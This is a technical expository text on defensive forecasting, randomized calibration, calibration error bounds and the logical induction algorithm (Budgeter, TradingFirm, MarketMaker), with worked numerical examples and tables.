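Against the threshold bettor, she can toss a fair coin and post 0.5 if it lands heads and 0.5 − d if it lands tails, where d is a small number. With d = 0.02, the results are as follows:

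| Coin | Credence | Shares traded | Profit if true (dollars) | Profit if false (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | sell 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tails | 0.48 | buy 1 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Average | | | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In general the expected profit is

$$\tfrac12(-0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5 + d) = \frac d2 \ \text{ if true}, \qquad \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(-0.5 + d) = \frac d2 \ \text{ if false.}$$

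The forecaster can make her worst-case expected loss as small as she likes, but she can't make it zero. If she posts a price below 0.5 exactly half the time, the bettor buys as often as they sell and pays less on average than they receive, so they expect a profit whether or not the claim is true. If she posts low prices more often than that, the bettor expects a profit when the claim is true, and if she posts them less often, the bettor expects a profit when it is false.

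With a fixed d of 0.02, the bettor expects to gain a cent in every round, so the total expected gain grows without limit. If d halves after each round, the total expected gain stays below 2 cents, but the forecasts need more and more decimal places. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows that this growing precision is unavoidable in general, using a counterexample like Oakes's that defeats randomized forecasts of limited precision.

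The guarantee is about averages, and in any one round the bettor still wins or loses about 50 cents. Over 10,000 rounds, luck will typically move the bettor's total by about 50 dollars in either direction. By comparison, the same bettor is certain to make at least 5,000 dollars if outcomes follow Dawid's rule.

Randomising the forecast gives no protection if an adversary can see the result of the coin toss before deciding whether the claim comes true. The adversary can then make the claim true when the forecast is 0.48 and false when it is 0.50, so the bettor wins every time. Foster and Hart compare this to a game in which a player's best strategy is to move at random, which stops working once the opponent can see the move.

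### The minimax proof

Foster and Vohra introduced the randomizing approach in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). They describe forecasting as a game against Nature, which the forecaster wins if she may randomize and loses otherwise. Their forecaster only has to be calibrated, whereas Vovk and Shafer's result covers every betting test, including tests of finer laws such as the law of the iterated logarithm. Vovk and Shafer require each round's policy to be bounded, but it need not be continuous.

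The proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games between two players with opposite interests and finitely many moves. Suppose a player can keep her expected loss below some level whenever she knows the probabilities of her opponent's moves. By the theorem, she can do equally well without knowing them if she chooses her own move at random with suitable probabilities.

Suppose the bettor never trades more than M shares, and trades S(p) shares at price p. If the forecaster knew that the claim would be true with probability q, she could post q, and the bettor's expected profit would be S(q) × (q − q) = 0. The theorem needs a finite list of prices, so she uses a grid with spacing d and posts the grid price nearest to q. This is off by at most d/2, so the bettor's expected profit is at most Md/2. By the minimax theorem, there are probabilities π(p) for the grid prices such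 that

$$\sum_p \pi(p)\, S(p)\,(w - p) \ \le\ \frac{Md}{2} \qquad \text{for both } w = 0 \text{ and } w = 1.$$

The threshold bettor has M = 1, so the bound is d/2, which is exactly what the coin toss achieves.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) outline a similar proof that covers a whole sequence of days at once. If the forecaster knew how Nature was randomizing, she could calculate the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Her forecasts would then be calibrated to within about 1/k. The minimax theorem turns this into a randomized method that needs no knowledge of Nature.

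Over many rounds, Vovk and Shafer account for luck by letting the forecaster place fair bets on her own randomizing device. Suppose d is 0.02 and the claim is true. The bettor gains 52 cents if the device picks 0.48 and loses 50 cents if it picks 0.50. The forecaster can place a side bet that wins 51 cents in the first case and loses 51 cents in the second. Either way, the result of her side bet is within 1 cent of the bettor's. If d shrinks quickly enough, the bettor can get rich only if the forecaster also gets rich from her side bets, which would mean the device is not picking forecasts with the right probabilities.

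For yes-or-no events such as rain, Foster and Hart give a method simple enough to carry out by hand. The forecaster restricts herself to a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. For each grid value x, she tracks a gap G(x), the number of rainy days when she forecast x minus the number expected at that forecast. If some gap is zero, she forecasts that value. If no gap is zero, the gap is positive at 0, since there cannot be fewer than zero rainy days, and negative at 1 for a similar reason, so it must change from positive to negative between two neighboring values. She randomizes between those two, with probabilities chosen to make the average gap zero.

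Suppose the gaps are +2 at 0.3 and −3 at 0.4. She posts 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. A bettor who trades G(x) shares at price x then has an expected profit of 12 cents whether or not it rains. A variant that uses average errors instead of total gaps reduces the long-run average calibration error to half the grid spacing, which is 0.05 here, and no method on the same grid can guarantee less.

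### Smearing the policy

The forecaster can also derive her random forecast from the theorem for continuous policies. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) does this by replacing the bettor's trade at each price with a weighted average of the trades at nearby prices, with weights that vary continuously. The averaged policy is continuous, so it has a safe price. The forecaster then draws her forecast at random from the prices near the safe one, using the averaging weights as probabilities.

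For the threshold bettor, take grid prices of 0.48, where the bettor buys one share, and 0.50, where they sell one. Smearing joins these two trades with a straight line:

| Price | 0.48 | 0.485 | 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trade | buy 1 | buy 1 | buy 1 | buy 1 | sell 1 |
| Smeared trade | buy 1 | buy 0.5 | none | sell 0.5 | sell 1 |
| Weight on 0.48 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

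The smeared policy trades nothing at 0.49, where the weights on 0.48 and 0.50 are equal. This gives the same coin toss as before.

Vovk proves that the forecaster can randomise among forecasts that are as close together as she likes, and that she never needs more of them than there are outcomes, so two are enough for a yes-or-no claim. He credits Sham Kakade and Dean Foster with noticing earlier that some calibration results need very little randomness. In their approach, the forecaster computes a single forecast and randomises only when rounding it. For example, she could round 0.726 to 0.73 with probability 0.6 and to 0.72 with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at 0.726.

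### Does continuity cost anything?

In a 2006 talk, Vovk describes continuity and randomness as two natural "cheats" that get around Dawid's example. Vovk and Shafer defend assuming continuity by arguing that nobody can carry out a policy that jumps. Suppose a program reads the digits of a forecast one at a time to decide whether the forecast is below 0.5. If the digits are 0.4999..., the program can't be sure however many it reads, because a later digit might be smaller than 9, which would put the forecast below 0.5, or the 9s might go on forever, which would make it exactly 0.5. In general, a program can compute a function of real numbers only if the function is continuous. Vovk and Shafer add that the strategies in their book for testing the laws of probability are all continuous. On this view, a continuous policy can test for anything that a real observer could detect.

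This argument relies on the forecaster being able to post any real number. Actual forecasts have a few digits, and many weather forecasters use only one decimal place (Foster and Vohra 2011). Any program can distinguish 0.49 from 0.50. Continuity also no longer guarantees a safe price when prices come in whole cents. Suppose a bettor trades 99 − 200p shares at price p, with a cap of one share in either direction. This policy is continuous, and its only safe price is 0.495. A forecaster who posts whole cents can't use that price, and at 0.49 and 0.50 this bettor does exactly what the threshold bettor does. The forecaster therefore has to use finer prices than the bettor can respond to or choose randomly between the coarse ones.

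People who use forecasts also often act on thresholds. Foster and Hart describe a traveler who unpacks an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 70 percent, a timid one who does so above 20 percent, and a lender who refuses credit above some chance of bankruptcy. Ordinary calibration, which treats each forecast value separately, lets all of them use the forecasts as if they were true probabilities.

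But Foster and Hart also argue that these people lose little if they respond continuously. Someone whose threshold is 70 percent hardly cares whether she takes an umbrella when the forecast is 69 or 71 percent, so near the threshold she could randomize, taking it with a probability that rises gradually with the forecast. Continuous tests would then be enough for her. This is convincing for people who use forecasts to make their own decisions, but it doesn't help against a bettor who is looking for a weakness and has no reason to respond continuously.

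The two approaches protect the forecaster from different opponents:

| | One credence | Random credence |
|---|---|---|
| Policies covered | Continuous | Any bounded policy |
| Bettor's profit in a round | Never positive | Small on average, but may be large in one round |
| If the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome | Still safe | Unsafe |

The last row matters most when people react to forecasts. Rain doesn't depend on what the forecaster posts, so she can safely publish a random forecast in the morning. But a published forecast that a bank will fail could cause withdrawals, and the outcome would then depend on the number she drew. Randomizing is therefore least reliable for the events that could most plausibly behave like Dawid's adversary. A single credence is still safe here, but only from continuous policies.

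### Policies that may trade any amount at the threshold

Another remedy is to change what the bettor does at the jump. Suppose the bettor still buys one share below 0.5 and sells one above it, but at exactly 0.5 will accept any trade between buying one and selling one. This is a *set-valued policy*, since at some prices it gives a range of trades instead of a single one. The forecaster can then post 0.5 and choose no trade, so the bettor makes no profit.

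This naturally describes a bettor who thinks a share is worth 50 cents. At that price they expect no gain or loss from any trade, so they have no reason to prefer one amount to another. Similarly, a stock exchange may fill only part of an order to buy up to 100 shares at a stated price.

The result extends to several claims. Let Q(p) be the set of trades that the bettor will accept at prices p. Each set must be nonempty and convex, so that the bettor also accepts every mixture of two acceptable trades. The graph of Q must also be closed, which means that if the bettor accepts certain trades at prices that approach p, they accept the limit of those trades at p. If the trades are bounded, there are prices p and an acceptable trade q in Q(p) such that

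$$\sum_i q_i\,(w_i - p_i) \le 0 \quad \text{in every world } w.$$

This follows from Kakutani's fixed point theorem.

Smearing gives the same result. Foster and Hart's version replaces the trade at each price with an average of the trades at prices within a distance d. As d shrinks toward zero, the safe prices of the smeared policies have a limit point, because the set of price lists is compact. The trades at those safe prices approach a mixture of trades that the bettor makes at prices arbitrarily close to the limit point. If the bettor accepts that mixture, the bettor's profit at the limit point is zero or less in every world.

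For example, suppose a bettor buys 3 shares below 0.6 and sells 1 share above it. Under a set-valued version of this policy, the bettor accepts any trade from buying 3 to selling 1 at a price of 0.6, so the forecaster posts 0.6 and trades nothing. A randomizing forecaster would instead post a price just below 0.6 a quarter of the time and just above it otherwise, making the average trade zero. With the set-valued policy, the forecaster has no random draw to hide and the bettor cannot profit at all. However, the bettor must let the forecaster choose the amount traded at the threshold, which a bettor who insists on selling a full share at exactly 0.5 does not allow.

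### How fast ordinary calibration error grows

Randomizing makes ordinary calibration possible, but it remains harder than smooth calibration. The total error over T rounds is

$$\sum_p \bigl|\,m(p) - p\,n(p)\,\bigr|,$$

where n(p) is the number of times the forecaster posted p, and m(p) is the number of those times that the event happened. If she forecast 0.3 on 100 days and it rained on 36 of them, those days add 6 to the error.

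Foster and Vohra's 1998 result gives an expected error of order T<sup>2/3</sup> over T rounds. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains where the exponent comes from. With m possible forecasts, the errors at the separate values total about √(mT), and rounding adds up to about T/m. The two are equal, at about T<sup>2/3</sup>, when m is T<sup>1/3</sup>. For a million rounds, this means 100 possible forecasts and a total error of order 10,000, or about 0.01 per round.

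Nobody improved the exponent for more than two decades. In 2025, Yuval Dagan and colleagues reduced it by a small, unspecified amount, using a game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other must put a plus or a minus in it. Before doing so, the second player may erase any minus signs to the left of the cell and any plus signs to its right. The first player wants as many signs as possible to remain at the end.

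The signs represent errors that the forecaster has not yet corrected. A plus at 0.6 means that past forecasts of 0.6 were too low. If the probability of rain is now 0.5, she can forecast 0.6 again, which is too high by 0.1 and cancels part of the old error. This is why the second player can erase a plus to the right of the chosen cell. A strategy that leaves few signs therefore gives a forecasting method with a small calibration error.

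This argument first assumes that the forecaster knows the probability of each outcome. The minimax theorem then removes that assumption but doesn't give a practical method. In July 2026, Zhang replaced the true probabilities with estimates and added a correction for their errors. The resulting method runs in polynomial time and still has an exponent below 2/3.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3. Dai and Fishelson simplified the strategy for placing signs from four phases to two, which made it possible to search for good parameters numerically. They also used fewer copies of the game.

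Lower bounds have also improved. Tossing a fair coin forces an error of order √T. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the exponent to 0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to 0.54389. The table shows each power of T for a million rounds without the constant factors, so it compares growth rates and does not predict actual errors.

| Result | Order of the error | With T = 1,000,000 |
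|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, Foster and Vohra (1998) | T<sup>0.6667</sup> | 10,000 |
| Upper bound, Dai and Fishelson (2026) | T<sup>0.6629</sup> | 9,500 |
| Lower bound, Dagan and colleagues (2025) | T<sup>0.5439</sup> | 1,830 |
| Lower bound, Qiao and Valiant (2021) | T<sup>0.528</sup> | 1,470 |
| Lower bound from a fair coin | T<sup>0.5</sup> | 1,000 |

The best possible exponent is therefore between about 0.544 and 0.663. Even the lower end is above the 0.5 that a forecaster can guarantee for smooth calibration without hiding anything.

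## The view that credences should withstand every efficient trader over time

Answering one known policy protects a forecaster from only one bettor, whereas coherence requires her to recognize every logical truth. The *logical induction criterion* is a requirement between these two. It applies to a forecaster who posts a belief state every day while some process, such as a community of mathematicians, keeps adding to a list of proved statements. Garrabrant and colleagues say that she meets the criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits her. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its policy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

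This view weakens the Dutch book test because no reasoner with limited time can pass it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, so a coherent forecaster must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1+1=2. A forecaster who hasn't calculated the digit can't avoid losing to someone who has, but she can prevent an efficient program from winning without limit. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, had called for a weaker test along these lines.

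Polynomial time is a convenient limit on the traders but not an essential one. With a stricter limit, the forecaster would have less work to do but would notice fewer patterns. The traders must also write their policies as formulas that combine prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and division by a number that is at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so the policies are too.

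### Budgeter

The forecaster could apply the Fixed Point Lemma to the sum of many traders' policies, but then a foolish trader's losses could hide a clever trader's gains.

Suppose that each day brings a new claim, which someone refutes the next day. A foolish trader buys 4 shares at any price. A clever trader buys 1.5 × (0.25 − p) shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. Together they are net buyers at every price, so the forecaster posts a credence of 1 every day. The foolish trader loses 4 dollars a day. The clever trader sells 1.125 shares a day at a dollar each and keeps the money, at no risk. The pair loses 2.875 dollars a day, so the forecaster is safe from their combined trades, but the clever trader is still exploiting her.

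She can't solve this by screening out traders that will never profit. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) proves that no program can decide, for every trading program, whether it will ever be in profit, even if the price rises by 1 every day. A trader could wait for some other computation to finish before it starts buying, so predicting whether it will ever profit would mean solving the halting problem.

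Garrabrant and colleagues instead let every trader take part, but run each one through a procedure called Budgeter, which limits its losses to a budget of b dollars. For each world w that the proofs so far allow, let H(w) be the trader's gain to date and L(w) the amount that today's trade would lose. Budgeter multiplies the whole trade by

$$\min_w \ \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{L(w)}{b + H(w)}\right)}.$$

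If the trade cannot lose more than what remains of the budget, the factor is 1 and the trade is unchanged. If it could lose twice what remains, Budgeter halves the trade. Once the trader's losses reach b in some possible world, Budgeter stops it permanently, even if a later proof rules that world out. A trader that never comes close to losing b dollars trades as before. The factor varies continuously with today's prices, so the forecaster can still find a fixed point.

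Budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the list of proofs, since the search for safe credences also covers logically impossible worlds. The proofs affect the forecaster's credences because traders who bet against them run out of money.

### TradingFirm

A second procedure, TradingFirm, combines the traders. It needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can reliably determine whether another program is efficient. The list therefore contains every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit makes no trade. Trader k joins on day k.

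TradingFirm also doesn't know how much a trader must risk in order to win. It therefore enters each trader infinitely many times, with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on, and gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. The combined policy on day n is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b} \times (\text{trade of trader } k \text{ with budget } b).$$

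A computer can calculate this infinite sum in finite time. It can use the formulas for a trader's policies to calculate an upper bound C on the trader's losses up to day n. Every copy with a budget above C makes the same trade as the trader itself, and the weights of these copies add up to 2<sup>−k−C</sup>. The computer then only has to calculate the trades of the remaining copies separately, and there are finitely many of them.

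The two procedures fit into a daily loop:

1. TradingFirm uses the past credences and the proofs so far to write out the combined policy.
2. The forecaster searches for credences at which this policy earns no more than the day's tolerance, which starts at 50 cents and halves daily.
3. She posts these credences, and they become part of the record for the next day.

This makes her safe from every trader on the list. With these tolerances, the combined policy never gains more than 1 dollar in total in any world. It also contains every copy of every trader. The copies can lose at most

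$$\sum_k \sum_b 2^{-k-b} \times b = 2 \text{ dollars}$$

between them, after weighting. If the copy of trader k with budget b is G dollars ahead in some possible world, then 2<sup>−k−b</sup>G − 2 is at most 1, so G is at most 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars.

Suppose that some efficient trader exploits her. Its losses have a limit, so one of its copies has a budget too large to ever restrict its trades. That copy misses the trades before day k, but this changes its total by only a fixed amount. Its gains would then grow past 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup>, which is impossible. The guarantee is weak against traders far down the list, since even with a budget of 1 dollar the tenth trader may gain up to 6,144 dollars.

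### Two traders over two days

Suppose the foolish trader is first on the list and the clever one is second. On day 1, only the foolish one trades. All its copies buy at every price, so the forecaster posts a credence of 1 (ignoring the tolerance). At that price, 4 shares cost 4 dollars, which some copies can't afford. Someone then refutes the claim, and every copy loses what it spent.

A new claim appears on day 2. The fool's surviving copies again try to buy 4 shares, while the clever trader trades 1.5 × (0.25 − p). A credence of 0.5 balances their trades.

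| Copy of the foolish trader | Weight | Shares bought on day 1 at 1 dollar | Money left (dollars) | Shares bought on day 2 at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget 2 | 1/8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget 3 | 1/16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget 4 | 1/32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget 5 | 1/64 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Budget 6 or more | 1/64 in total | 4 | 2 or more | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 0.9375 | | 0.09375 |

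At 50 cents, the clever trader sells 0.375 shares. It risks less than a dollar, so no budget restricts it. The weights of its copies add up to 1/4, so after weighting it sells 0.09375 shares, which exactly cancels the fool's purchases.

Without budgets, the fool's weighted purchase on day 2 would have been 2 shares, and the credence would have stayed at 1. One bad day reduces the fool's influence by more than 90 percent. If the claims keep turning out false and no other trader joins, the fool's copies go broke one after another and the credence moves toward 0.25. Traders who join later and sell at lower prices can then push it down further.

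### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. Their theory directly requires only two of these, that a program can compute the credences and that no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten follow from these two. The proofs show that if the credences lacked any of the ten, some efficient trader could exploit them.

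| Property of a logical inductor | Trader who would profit otherwise |
|---|---|
| The credence in each claim converges | Buys when it is low and sells when it is high |
| The limiting credences are coherent | Makes the matching Dutch book every day once the prices have nearly settled and the relevant proof has arrived |
| If a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, the credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 | Buys a theorem priced noticeably below 1, waits for the proof, then buys another |
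| If exactly one claim in each group is true, the credences in the group come to add up to 1 | Buys one share of each when the total is too low, sells one of each when it is too high, and waits for the result |
| If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the credence that a distant digit is 7 approaches 0.1 | Buys when the credence is well below 0.1 and wins one bet in ten |
| A claim that nobody can refute keeps a limiting credence above 0 | Spends 50 cents when the credence falls below 1/2, 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on |
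| Credences about today's credences become accurate | Reads today's prices and bets on statements about them |
| Today's credence matches the expected future credence | If a claim costs less than bets that pay its future price, buys the claim, sells the bets, and later sells the claim at that price |

The trader in the sixth row spends at most a dollar in total. It buys at least one share each time, so if the credence fell to 0, the trader would own more and more shares of a claim that might still be true.

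Several of these traders switch abruptly from buying to selling, which the rules forbid. The full proofs replace them with continuous traders that behave almost the same way.

Some logicians reasonably wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general law, such as "every number has property F", as she checks more and more instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable method can do this while also having coherent limiting credences. A logical inductor has coherent limiting credences but lacks this certainty about general laws.

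### Why the credences converge

If the credence in some claim never settles, it falls below some level, say 0.40, and rises above a higher one, say 0.60, infinitely often. An efficient trader can exploit this without ever owning more than one share.

Let H be the fraction of a share that the trader holds. At prices of 0.40 or less, the trader buys 1 − H, bringing its holding to a full share. It buys a smaller part of that amount as the price rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and nothing above 0.45. It starts to sell at 0.55, sells a larger part of its holding as the price rises, and sells everything at 0.60 or more. This policy is continuous, and a short formula describes it in terms of past and present prices.

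Let S be the total number of shares the trader has sold so far. It must have bought S + H shares, none for more than 45 cents, and it sold none for less than 55 cents. Its cash is therefore at least

$$0.55\,S - 0.45\,(S + H) \ \ge\ 0.10\,S - 0.45.$$

The trader's remaining holding can't be worth less than nothing, so the trader never risks more than 45 cents. Each time the credence swings from below 0.40 to above 0.60, S grows by 1 and the trader gains at least another 10 cents. Infinitely many swings would give the trader unlimited gains, so it would exploit the forecaster. The same argument applies to any two levels, so the credence in every claim has a limit.

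In the algorithm built from Budgeter and TradingFirm, the number of swings has a known bound. If this trader is tenth on the list, a budget of 1 dollar is enough for it, so it can gain at most 6,144 dollars. The credence can therefore make at most about 61,000 such swings after day 10, but this bound does not determine when the last one will happen.

### No computable bound on the wait

No computable function gives the time that the forecaster's credence in a theorem will take to approach 1. Such a function would take any statement and any margin, and return a day after which the credence stays within that margin of 1, provided the statement is a theorem.

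A program could then decide whether any statement of arithmetic is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof and finds one if the statement is a theorem. The second computes the statement's credences and compares them with the dates the function gives for smaller and smaller margins. If the statement is not a theorem, its credence has a limit below 1, so it eventually misses one of these dates, which shows that there is no proof. One of the searches would always finish. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide which statements are theorems, so the function can't exist.

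This weakens the theory's most striking guarantee. Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of theorems whose proofs take 10 days, 100 days, 1,000 days and so on. The forecaster will eventually be nearly certain of the nth theorem by day n, long before its proof arrives. But "eventually" could mean after a billion theorems, because the criterion doesn't restrict credences over any finite stretch of days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every credence to 0 on day 23 and the sequence would still be a logical inductor.

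*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

### Why the forecaster must out-compute the traders

A logical inductor can't run in polynomial time. If it did, an efficient trader could run the same program and learn each day's credences before the inductor posts them.

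This would bring back Dawid's adversary. For each day n, arithmetic can express a sentence that is true exactly when the forecaster's credence in it on day n is below 0.5. The trader runs the forecaster's program and learns the credence, so it knows whether the sentence is true. If the credence is below 0.5, the trader declares that it will buy one share at any price, and otherwise that it will sell one at any price. Either way, it gains at least 50 cents. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it never risks more than a dollar, so it exploits the forecaster.

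Continuity does not protect the forecaster here, because the trader calculates the credence for itself instead of reacting to the posted price. Its policy for each day is therefore constant, and so continuous. The trader's time limit protects the forecaster. Her algorithm runs the programs of more and more traders and then searches for credences, and a trader that tried to repeat all this would exceed the limit.

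Svozil examines the same contest with no time limit on either side. For every deterministic trading program that outputs exact positions, he constructs a computable series of prices on which every position loses. The next price is 10 percent lower if the trader holds shares and 10 percent higher if it has sold shares short. For example, a trader might buy one share at a price of 100, then go short by one share, and then stop. The next two prices would be 90 and 99, so it would lose 10 and then 9.

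The advantage reverses if the trader has the program that sets the prices. As long as the price always moves, the trader can compute each change in advance and profit every time. Each construction works separately, but both can't succeed in the same contest, because each side would have to know the other's move before making its own. In logical induction, the side with more computing time can compute the other's move and respond to it.

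The comparison is limited because Svozil's market sets price changes that hurt the trader, whereas the forecaster sets only a credence, and the share's payout depends on mathematical facts. She can stop traders from making unlimited profits, but she can't ensure that they lose money.

Svozil also finds a limit when a trading program gives only closer and closer approximations to its position. It may then never become clear whether the position is exactly zero, and for some traders no computable series of prices makes every active position lose. There is still a computable series that keeps the trader's total gain at or below zero.

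### Every unexploitable sequence comes from a market

The algorithm produces credences by simulating a market. In one sense, every other logical inductor can also be seen as a market, because any sequence of credences that no efficient trader exploits is also a sequence of prices in a market that contains all the efficient traders.

We can combine all the efficient traders, with their budgets and weights, into one policy and add another trader who always takes the opposite side. When the others together buy 3 shares, this trader sells 3, so supply equals demand at the posted credences. In the original algorithm, the forecaster takes this opposite side herself.

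Without the budgets, the argument would work for any credences, even foolish ones. The extra trader loses whatever the others gain, so if the others exploited the credences, it would run out of money and could no longer balance their trades. If the credences are unexploitable, the others' total gains have a limit, so some finite budget lets the extra trader keep balancing their trades forever.

This result shows less about how a logical inductor works than it may seem to. The extra trader would cancel the others' trades at other prices too, so the forecaster's credences are not the only prices the market allows. The extra trader also doesn't have to be efficient. A logical inductor could calculate its credences quite differently and still match the prices in such a market.

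### From credences to decisions

An obvious way to choose between options is to calculate the expected reward of each from a logical inductor's credences. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this method has trouble with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In their theory, an agent is judged only by the rewards it actually receives.

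The agent faces one decision after another. In each, it picks an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a rule that also recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

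Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money, much as a foolish trader does under Budgeter. But it can recover, because the agent gives hypothesis number i an allowance in round n, for example 1/(n × i²). These allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time for each hypothesis, so the agent never permanently rules one out. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which in this example is about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round.

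One of their examples resembles Dawid's adversary. The first option always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The agent in the auction learns to take the first option almost every time. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must then be at least 0.5, and only the first option pays that much when chosen.

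This agent must also use more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. If it didn't, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never do what the hypothesis recommends. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs only g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as its designer likes. It doesn't have to search for a fixed point, because the bids don't depend on the result of the auction.

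Unlike the logical induction criterion, the conditions do not guarantee anything like coherent beliefs, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version would. The conditions also leave much of the agent's behavior undetermined. When two such agents play a game against each other, they can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee with a fixed move, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

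## How much profit to tolerate and what the search costs

A logical inductor must find safe credences every day, but the Fixed Point Lemma proves only that they exist. Some policies have no safe credence that a program can write down as a fraction. Suppose a bettor trades 1 − 2p² shares at price p. The bettor buys at a price of 0, sells at a price of 1, and trades nothing only when p² is 1/2. The only safe credence is therefore 1/√2, about 0.7071, which is irrational.

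Whether some list of safe credences consists entirely of fractions depends on the operations in the policy's formula. Such a list exists if the formula uses only addition, subtraction, maximum, minimum and multiplication by fixed fractions. This follows from a general theorem about fixed points that *Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives* (2021) applies to debts between banks. Logical induction also lets traders multiply prices together. Budgeter can introduce such products even for traders who don't use them, because the possible loss on a trade is a quantity times a price, and the quantity may itself depend on prices.

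Exact answers can also be impossible to compute. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, mentions proofs that no general program can find fixed points of functions supplied as programs. A method that can only evaluate the function at points it chooses cannot guarantee an answer close to a true fixed point in any finite amount of time.

Tolerating a small profit removes both problems. For each assignment of true and false to the traded claims, the bettor's profit is a continuous function of the credences. The maximum profit is the largest of finitely many such functions, so it is also continuous. It is at most zero at an exact fixed point, so it stays below any given positive tolerance in some region around that point. That region contains credences that are all fractions. For example, at a credence of 0.7, the bettor who trades 1 − 2p² shares buys 0.02 shares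 and makes at most 0.6 cents.

### The search through fractions

Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact in a procedure called MarketMaker. On day n it works as follows:

1. Read the policy's formula and list the claims it trades. Give every other claim a credence of 0.
2. Go through all possible lists of fractions between 0 and 1 for the traded claims, in some fixed order.
3. For each list, calculate the bettor's trades and the resulting profit under every assignment of true and false to those claims.
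4. Stop at the first list where the largest of these profits is at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars.

Each check is exact because the permitted operations turn fractions into fractions. The search always ends, without MarketMaker ever calculating the fixed point, because continuity guarantees that the sequence contains an acceptable list.

With n traded claims, step 3 covers 2<sup>n</sup> assignments, but there is a shortcut. The assignments include logically absurd ones, so the most profitable one simply makes every purchased claim true and every sold claim false. The maximum profit is therefore

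$$\sum_i \max\bigl(Q_i(p)\,(1-p_i),\ -Q_i(p)\,p_i\bigr),$$

which takes only n small calculations. The expensive part is the number of lists that the search may have to try.

Against the earlier bettor, who buys 8 − 10p shares with a cap of one share in either direction, the only safe credence is 0.8. The table lists the fractions tried, in order of increasing denominator.

| Credence | Shares traded | Maximum profit (dollars) |
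|---|---|---|
| 0 | buy 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | sell 1 | 1.000 |
| 1/2 | buy 1 | 0.500 |
| 1/3 | buy 1 | 0.667 |
| 2/3 | buy 1 | 0.333 |
| 1/4 | buy 1 | 0.750 |
| 3/4 | buy 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1/5 | buy 1 | 0.800 |
| 2/5 | buy 1 | 0.600 |
| 3/5 | buy 1 | 0.400 |
| 4/5 | none | 0 |

With a tolerance of 1/2, the search stops at 1/2. With a tolerance of 1/8, it stops at 3/4, where the profit is exactly 1/8. With a tolerance of 0.01, it continues to 4/5.

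Many other credences would also pass at a tolerance of 0.01. If the credence is a small distance x below 0.8, the bettor buys 10x shares and gains at most 10x(0.2 + x) dollars. If it is x above 0.8, the bettor sells 10x shares and gains at most 10x(0.8 + x) dollars. Setting each expression equal to 0.01 gives an acceptable range from about 0.7951 to 0.8012. The range extends further below 0.8 than above because a buyer at 80 cents can gain only 20 cents a share, while a seller can gain 80.

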